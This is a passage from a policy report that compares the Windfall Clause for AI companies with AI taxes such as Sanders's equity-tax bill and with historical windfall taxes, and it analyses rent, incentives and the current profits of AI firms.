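Governments already have elections, courts and the power to compel payment. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that democratic institutions often distribute wealth more legitimately than private ones, and that firms might comply with a tax more reliably than with the Clause. They also acknowledged that the Clause shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves the AI itself in private hands. Any shares a signatory used as payment would carry no votes.

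A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would give the public a share of control as well as money. According to Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest American AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought would harm the public. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports that the tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate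 them from their AI business.

Two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposed a tax paid in shares in *Sharing the Algorithm*. They argued that an owner can learn of a firm's plans and influence them early, while a regulator often reacts after the event. A tax in shares also reaches firms that have not yet made a profit. It would remove two weaknesses of the Windfall Clause, because the public would receive its stake at once instead of relying on a distant promise, and the size of the stake would not depend on the firm's declared profit.

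O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fund that would buy AI companies' shares and give the public the votes, but they thought it would be extremely expensive and that directors would resist. Companies commonly use "poison pills", which make a hostile purchase ruinously expensive once the buyer's stake reaches a threshold that can be as low as 10–15%. The share structure of Alphabet, Google's parent, would make it impossible to buy a meaningful stake. A tax paid in newly issued shares avoids these obstacles, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to sue, arguing that the tax is an unconstitutional taking of their property. If a court agreed, the government might have to pay fair market value for the shares, which Sanders estimates at about $7 trillion.

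After Sanders introduced his bill, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and President Trump proposed voluntary versions. OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the government a 5% stake, according to an extract on TaxProf Blog (2026) from *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, a TIME article by Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026). They argued in the article that a tax would do more than any alternative to make the public a lasting part-owner of AI. In a fuller argument, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they predicted that firms would negotiate voluntary deals in private and hand over non-voting shares, and that a later administration could undo the deals. They called such deals a form of corruption, in which companies would offer shares to stall regulation.

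Some of this applies to the Windfall Clause. A signatory would contract with a distributor, so a new president could not simply cancel the agreement, and the firm would not be negotiating with an official who could trade favours. But a firm's strongest reason for signing is to ward off heavy taxes or seizure, and signing might also win it gentler regulation. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged the worry that the Clause could give firms political cover, but replied that it might still be worth having if the public kept up the pressure.

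Public ownership has a capture problem too. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argues that a government with a stake in AI companies can't regulate them neutrally, since it already "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them". The annual dividend would make this worse, because strict rules that cut the companies' profits would also cut a payment to every voter, giving politicians a reason to avoid such rules. Sanders's commission would be far more accountable than a fund run by a chief executive, but it would have its own reasons to favour growth over caution.

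### Which is easier to obtain

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues judged a voluntary commitment more achievable than an enforceable tax with proceeds distributed globally. They added that a firm with a windfall could spend heavily on lobbying against any new tax, so a commitment made beforehand would be safer. Passing the tax early would also avoid that lobbying, but a later legislature could repeal it, whereas a firm cannot cancel a contract on its own.

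Taxing AI has since become a mainstream proposal. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a windfall profits tax and public ownership among its options. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes proposals from Democrats to tax the energy that data centres use and the tokens, or units of data, that AI models process. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad", and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has written that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy". Mike Rounds, another Republican senator, objected that a tax would slow AI development in America and send it elsewhere. Roll Call also found little momentum behind the dozens of AI bills in Congress. Voluntary commitments have also been hard to obtain, as no major firm appears to have signed the Clause in more than six years.

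### Whom a national tax would leave out

O'Keefe and colleagues' best argument against relying on taxes is that a country taxes for the benefit of its own citizens. The companies most likely to earn a windfall are in rich countries, so national taxes would mostly redistribute money within those countries, while the Clause could send it anywhere. If a national government could spend the money better than a charity, the distributor could pay that government.

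The Sanders bill would pay dividends only to people in the United States, although Sanders justifies public ownership by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". The $350 billion annual dividend would come to a little over $40 per person if it were shared among the world's population. The argument that AI firms owe something to everyone whose writing and data they used supports a global claim at least as well as an American one. The commission would also answer only to American voters, although its decisions about AI could affect everybody.

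A national tax could still make a race safer. In the extended model it doesn't matter whether the winner gives up its share voluntarily, and a tax binds every firm in the country without anyone having to persuade them to sign. But it would not bind a foreign rival, which would keep its whole prize if it won. As with a fund that the winner controls, the effect then depends on how the rival views the spending. If a Chinese firm would rather see an American competitor keep its profits than see the American government spend them, the tax would make the race between them more dangerous.

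### Paying both

A firm that signed the Clause could later face a windfall tax as well. Because the Clause applies to profit before tax, the two obligations could together exceed 100% of profit. For example, a firm in the top bracket would owe 50 cents of each additional dollar under the Clause. If the government taxed profits at 60% and let the firm deduct donations only up to a tenth of its taxable income, the limit that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, the firm would also owe 54 cents in tax on that dollar and so lose four cents by earning it.

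Any tax rate above about 56% would have this effect in the top bracket. The firm's total bill would exceed its total profit only at a much higher rate, about 83% for the firm that earns $11 trillion when world output is $85 trillion. A government facing mass unemployment and one enormous company might consider a rate that high, but any rate above about 56% would already give the firm a reason to hold its profits down, which the bracket system was meant to prevent.

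O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that the Clause could give way to a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax, but not to a poorly planned national one. Because drafters could hardly define that distinction in advance, a signatory would petition an independent international body to decide whether a particular tax qualified. The firm would petition whenever it owed less under the tax than under the Clause, and it would want sympathetic people on that body. If the body rejected a national tax, the firm would owe both.

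A simpler solution is to apply the Clause to profit after tax. The tax and the Clause together could then never exceed 100%, because the Clause would take at most half of what remained after tax. But governments would be paid first. At a tax rate of 80%, the distributor would receive ten cents of each additional dollar in the top bracket instead of fifty, and most of a windfall promised to the whole world would go to the country that taxed it.

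## Whether AI profits resemble the windfalls that governments tax

Governments that tax windfalls usually argue that the companies did little to earn the money and will behave no differently without it. The Windfall Clause is named after those taxes, but whether the same argument supports it depends on how much of an AI firm's profit is economic rent, meaning income beyond what was needed to bring the activity about.

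### Rent and quasi-rent

Suppose an oil company can produce from a field for $40 a barrel, including the return its investors require, and the price is $60. The other $20 is rent. A tax of half the rent still leaves the company $10 a barrel better off than if it had left the oil in the ground, so it drills with or without the tax. Baunsgaard and Vernon (2022), in *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, recommend taxing the rent from oil extraction. They point out that an ordinary corporate tax also falls on the normal return to shareholders, and that a royalty is charged regardless of costs. Either can stop a project that would go ahead under a tax on rent.

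A quasi-rent looks like rent once a firm has made an investment, but the firm would not have invested without the prospect of it. Suppose an AI model costs $10 billion to develop and has a one in ten chance of earning $100 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. On average, the firm breaks even. If the model succeeds, almost all of the $100 billion looks like rent, because the development money is already spent. A surprise tax of 50% would not make the firm switch the model off. But the next firm, expecting the same tax, would get back an average of only $5 billion on a $10 billion investment, so it would not invest.

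A government can avoid this effect by sharing the costs as well as the gains. If it also refunds half the development cost to every firm that tries, each firm risks $5 billion for an expected $5 billion and breaks even again. For a tax at rate t that treats costs and revenue alike:

**expected gain after tax = (1 − t) × (expected revenue − cost)**

If a tax falls only on economic rent, a project worth doing before the tax is still worth doing after it. But the Windfall Clause's illustrative formula can also fall on quasi-rent, the return a firm needs to recover its earlier investment, because it applies to each year's profit separately, with no credit for earlier losses and no refund for firms that fail.

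### Five tests for a windfall

Five questions help to show whether a gain is one that a government can tax at little cost:

- **Was it unexpected?** Investors who did not count on a gain would have invested without it.
- **Did outside events cause it?** If a war raised the price, taxing the gain does not discourage useful effort.
- **Is it temporary?** A one-off tax suits a one-off gain. A lasting one calls for a permanent tax.
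- **Is it tied to a place?** An oil field cannot move to a country with lower taxes.
- **Did it come from investment already made?** The firm cannot undo that investment to escape the tax.

Taxing even a gain that passes all five can discourage investment if investors expect the government to do it again. Baunsgaard and Vernon therefore prefer a permanent tax on rent, in place before anyone invests, to a temporary one imposed after prices jump. They add that investors may feel safer under the permanent tax, because a government that already collects more in good years is under less pressure to create a new one.

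### What past windfall taxes did

| Tax | What it applied to | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, crude oil, 1980–1988 | The price of a barrel above a base derived from 1979 prices | 30% to 70% at first, depending on the class of oil | About $79 billion in revenue, and domestic output 1.2% to 8% lower |
| United Kingdom, privatised utilities, 1997 | Nine times a company's average yearly profit in its first years after privatisation, minus its sale price | 23% | About £5.2 billion in revenue |
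| European Union, fossil fuel companies, 2022–2023 | Profit more than 20% above the 2018–2021 average | At least 33% | Adopted in October 2022, but could cover the whole of that year's profit |
| Norway, oil and gas | Profit after generous deductions for investment | About 85% of a project's profit, counting all taxes | Break-even price only $5 a barrel above that of offshore American projects |

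The American tax shows how much design matters. President Carter had promised to recover "huge and undeserved windfall profits" (Tax Notes, 2005), but Congress passed an excise on production, which raised the cost of each extra barrel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* estimates that the tax may have increased dependence on imported oil by 3% to 13%. Government analysts had projected $393 billion in revenue, according to Tax Notes' *CRS Finds That Windfall Profit Tax on Crude Is 'No Cash Cow'*, but companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the net gain was only about $40 billion. FRED's *Taxes on production and imports* puts receipts at $24.3 billion in 1981 and $0.4 billion in 1986, after oil prices collapsed. Congress repealed the tax in 1988.

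Norway takes about 85% of an oil project's profit, compared with about 40% for offshore projects in the United States, yet the oil price needed to make a project worthwhile is only slightly higher in Norway. Baunsgaard and Vernon attribute this to a tax that takes little from projects with low profits or high costs.

The British levy was openly retroactive. It was based on profits that the utilities had already earned, so it could hardly distort production. Its supporters argued that the state had sold the companies too cheaply and that the levy let the public recover part of what they were worth.

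### How AI profits compare

AI profits would not be much of a surprise, since investors have put in enormous sums in the hope of them. But those investors may not be expecting profits as large as those the Clause is meant for. World output in 2025 was roughly $117 trillion, so the 20% bracket would begin at a profit of about $1.17 trillion a year. By this report's calculation, a lasting profit of that size, beginning in nine years and discounted at 10%, would be worth about $5.5 trillion today. On those assumptions, a valuation of $1 trillion, close to Anthropic's earlier this year, implies at most an 18% chance of such an outcome, and less if the company would be worth anything otherwise.

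Outside events explain only part of AI profits. Firms produce advanced AI by spending heavily on research, whereas no oil company caused the price rises of 2022. Luck also matters, because several firms may do equally good work and only one may earn the large profits. But those profits are not pure rent, even if luck decides who earns them. A tax on lottery jackpots would reduce ticket sales, although winners have done nothing special to deserve the money. Similarly, investors in every competing lab are paying for a chance at the profits, and a levy on the winner makes that chance less valuable.

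No one knows how long AI profits would last. Rivals might copy a breakthrough within months, or economies of scale might leave one or two firms in control for decades. O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly worried about lasting concentration, and the IMF favours a permanent tax on lasting rents.

An AI business is also easier to move than an oil field, but its data centres are not, and governments have begun to tax those. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) reports that Virginia has charged data centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity since July 2026. The EU Tax Observatory's *A Modern Excess Profit Tax* (2022) instead proposes taxing the rise in a company's market value, wherever it books its profits. It estimated that a 33% tax on energy companies' gains between January and September 2022 would raise about €65 billion. Such a tax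 would reach AI developers that have high valuations and no profits, but they might have to pay it in shares. The Clause has an advantage over a tax on a mobile business, because a contract binds a signatory wherever it goes.

An AI firm's profit in any one year comes from investment it has already made. But AI firms must keep investing to stay ahead, so they and their backers will notice how a government treats past profits.

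On these tests, AI profits look more like the earnings from a successful new drug than the gains from an oil shock. Baunsgaard and Vernon mention such firm-specific rents, which come from patents or know-how, but say they tend to be smaller than location-specific rents in the extractive industries. In AI, firm-specific rents would make up most of the profit. Governments could still tax them. Denmark first applied its 1915 excess profits tax to traders who were growing rich on food exports to Germany, and later extended it to everyone else's excess profits. EconPol's *Excess Profit Taxes*, which describes this history, asks why governments should single out energy companies or banks today when information technology or pharmaceutical firms may have excess profits too.

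The size of a profit is also some evidence that it includes rent. Suppose investors put $1 trillion into a lab that has a one in ten chance of success, and require an average return of 10% a year. The lab must earn $1 trillion a year if it succeeds. If it earned $1.17 trillion a year, where the 20% bracket begins, most of its profit would be quasi-rent. If it earned $5 trillion, about four-fifths would be true rent. The case for the Clause as a tax on rent is therefore much stronger far above the threshold than just past it.

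### Whether the public has already paid for a share

Another argument for sharing AI profits is that the public supplied much of what made them possible, and it applies even if the profits were expected. O'Keefe and colleagues cite public investment in basic research, infrastructure and the education of engineers, and think it fair for the public to recoup some of it. Ramzanali adds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and judges that AI has almost certainly cost American public finances more than it has contributed. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also discuss the writers and artists whose work trained AI systems, often without consent or payment.

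This is a good reason for AI firms to pay something, but it does not explain why they should pay only after enormous success. A developer that earns $50 billion from other people's writing has used it as much as one that earns $2 trillion. Public research is also open to every competitor, so it cannot explain one firm's lead. And creators who have a claim for unpaid work need compensation now, from firms that may never owe anything under the Clause.

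The argument does help with incentives in one respect. If taxpayers carry part of the cost of AI development through research grants and tax breaks, a public share of the profits resembles the tax in the earlier formula, which shares both costs and profits. The match is loose because only some countries paid, and the Clause might send the money anywhere.

### Whether the Clause would slow innovation

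O'Keefe and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that the Clause applies only to extremely unlikely profits, which make up very little of a firm's present value, and that it always leaves the firm at least half of each extra dollar.

The point about present value is weak because an unlikely outcome can still account for most of a firm's value. If a lab has a 1% chance of being worth $10 trillion and a 99% chance of being worth $50 billion, two-thirds of its expected value comes from the 1% chance. In a footnote to their claim, O'Keefe and colleagues themselves point to contrary evidence on venture capital, where a few huge successes produce much of the return.

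The effect could still be modest, because the Clause takes a limited share. An investor who needs a 10% chance of success to break even would need about 11% if the Clause took a tenth of the payoff, as in the $5 trillion example. If it took a quarter, as it would from a firm earning $11 trillion when world output is $85 trillion, the investor would need about 13%, so only projects expected to do little better than break even would lose their funding.

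*Position* (2026), which favours a tax on AI usage, accepts the evidence that higher personal and corporate taxes reduce patenting, and acknowledges that leading AI firms might relocate to avoid them. It suggests that using thresholds and phasing in the tax once AI profits reach transformative levels would reduce these effects. The Windfall Clause already includes a threshold of this kind.

O'Keefe and colleagues also questioned whether a small slowdown would be bad. AI developers impose some of their risks on other people, and a firm that ignores those risks may move too fast. But a levy on profit is a crude remedy, because it takes as much from a careful developer as from a reckless one.

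### Where the profits are now

AI developers are growing quickly without making much profit. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and that the company blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Ramzanali describes OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as unprofitable, while the companies that sell infrastructure and distribute AI products make large profits.

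At least three of those companies appear to have passed the Clause's first threshold of about $117 billion. Alphabet made roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, Nvidia roughly $140 billion in its financial year to January 2026, and Microsoft roughly $124 billion in its financial year to June 2025. Under the illustrative function, Alphabet would have owed about $430 million, Nvidia about $230 million and Microsoft about $70 million, each less than 0.3% of the company's profit. Much of Alphabet's profit comes from advertising, which the formula counts like any other income. Alphabet's profit would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach the 20% bracket.

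If chip and cloud companies are the first to earn true windfalls, a Clause signed only by AI developers would not cover them. Suppose customers pay a developer $2 trillion a year, and the developer pays $1.6 trillion of that to suppliers that have not signed. Its profit would be at most $400 billion, and it would owe less than $3 billion under the Clause. If it kept the whole $2 trillion as profit, it would owe about $177 billion, even though customers would be paying the same amount for AI.

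Chip profits also fit the idea of a windfall somewhat better than developers' profits do. Factories cannot expand quickly, so when other firms' discoveries increase demand, chip prices can rise far above cost. But chip designers also spent years on research, and high prices encourage rivals to build the capacity that would end the shortage. Competition could also reduce profits throughout the supply chain, in which case users would benefit from lower prices and firms would owe nothing under the Clause.

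### A windfall in name only

The Clause departs from the usual meaning of a windfall in both its trigger and its timing. It is triggered by the size of a company's profit, which can differ sharply from rent. A company that earned $1.5 trillion on $20 trillion of capital would make an unremarkable 7.5% return, yet would owe about $77 billion. A company that earned $100 billion on $10 billion of capital would owe nothing, although nearly all its profit might be rent. Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, explain that a tax can fall on rent alone if, for instance, it gives firms an allowance for their capital. An allowance would fix these two cases, but a risky venture would also need relief for its failures.

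The Windfall Clause improves on the timing of most windfall taxes because a signatory agrees to it before the profits exist. The signatory cannot complain, as energy companies could in 2022, that the rules changed after it had invested. But later investors will know about the obligation and take it into account, so supporters of the Clause cannot claim that the levy affects nobody's behaviour. They have to justify it by the firm's consent and the case for sharing very large fortunes, not by the idea that the money was unearned.

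### The precedents in the 2020 report

O'Keefe and colleagues cited several cases in which windfalls had gone to the public. The largest are sovereign wealth funds, which together held more than $8 trillion, including over $1 trillion in Norway's. These funds show that an institution can manage enormous sums for future generations, but they are weak evidence of whether a private firm would hand such sums over, because governments created the funds with resource income or currency reserves they already controlled. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that difference.

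Union Minière's wartime uranium profits pass nearly all five tests. An unforeseen military project created the demand, and the company could not move its mine out of the Congo. Because the profits fit the tests so closely, the case is a poor guide to AI.

A small but more useful precedent comes from American sport. Local governments that subsidise a private arena sometimes put a "windfall clause" in the contract, which gives the public a share if the owner later sells the team at a large profit. As with the AI proposal, the owner agrees beforehand and pays only after a great success. The owner also gets the subsidy in return, which makes the promise easier to enforce and harder to dismiss as charity.

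Governments could copy this with AI infrastructure. Marsden reports that Wisconsin may forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax on data centres between 2024 and 2028, while a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle is being built there. A state could make such tax breaks conditional on receiving a share of later profits. It would need to act with other states, though, because a developer could otherwise build in a state that didn't ask for a share.

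### What governments propose to tax instead

Ramzanali's October 2026 survey includes a windfall profits tax among 34 tax options. Ten of the others fall on data centres, and the rest fall on targets such as chips, data, AI revenue and the replacement of workers. Many of them would raise money from companies that make no profit, which is a practical advantage while the main developers are losing money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a September 2026 bill that would tax tokens to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

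Taxing usage can discourage businesses from using AI productively, a drawback that taxing profit avoids. Lee Lockwood, an economist at the University of Virginia, is among those who would tax a person's private use of a chatbot but not a company's use of AI in production, according to an article excerpted on TaxProf Blog. On this view, governments should let businesses use as much AI as is profitable and then tax the profits. *Future tax policy*, which Korinek wrote with Lockwood, makes the same distinction between final services and productive investment. Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

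Others doubt that AI needs a special tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin said he did not expect AI to displace workers faster than society could handle, and that taxes on income and consumption would still work. Existing taxes are collecting some of the gains. Marsden cites an analysis by the Republican fiscal office of California's state Senate, which found that the state's revenue projections had risen by $53 billion over three budget years, reflecting capital gains driven by AI. But those gains depend on share prices and could disappear as quickly as the oil revenue of the 1980s did.

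Existing taxes work less well for countries that use AI without hosting the firms that own it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models the United Kingdom, finds that ordinary corporate tax would reach almost none of the AI rent, because the rent leaves the country as licence fees that local businesses deduct from their profits. A levy on AI revenue, or a tax withheld from the fees as they go abroad, would capture some of the rent, but a windfall profits tax in the firm's home country would not help the British treasury.

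Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have moved on to choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to achieve. Faivre and Cen suggest how the purpose might determine the choice. They consider taxes on rent a natural way to redistribute concentrated gains or pay for oversight, but not usually a way to discourage harm. A government worried about data centres' electricity use would do better to tax the electricity. If it is worried instead about one company earning a noticeable fraction of world output, a tax on very high profits is the closest match, although it may raise nothing from AI developers for years.
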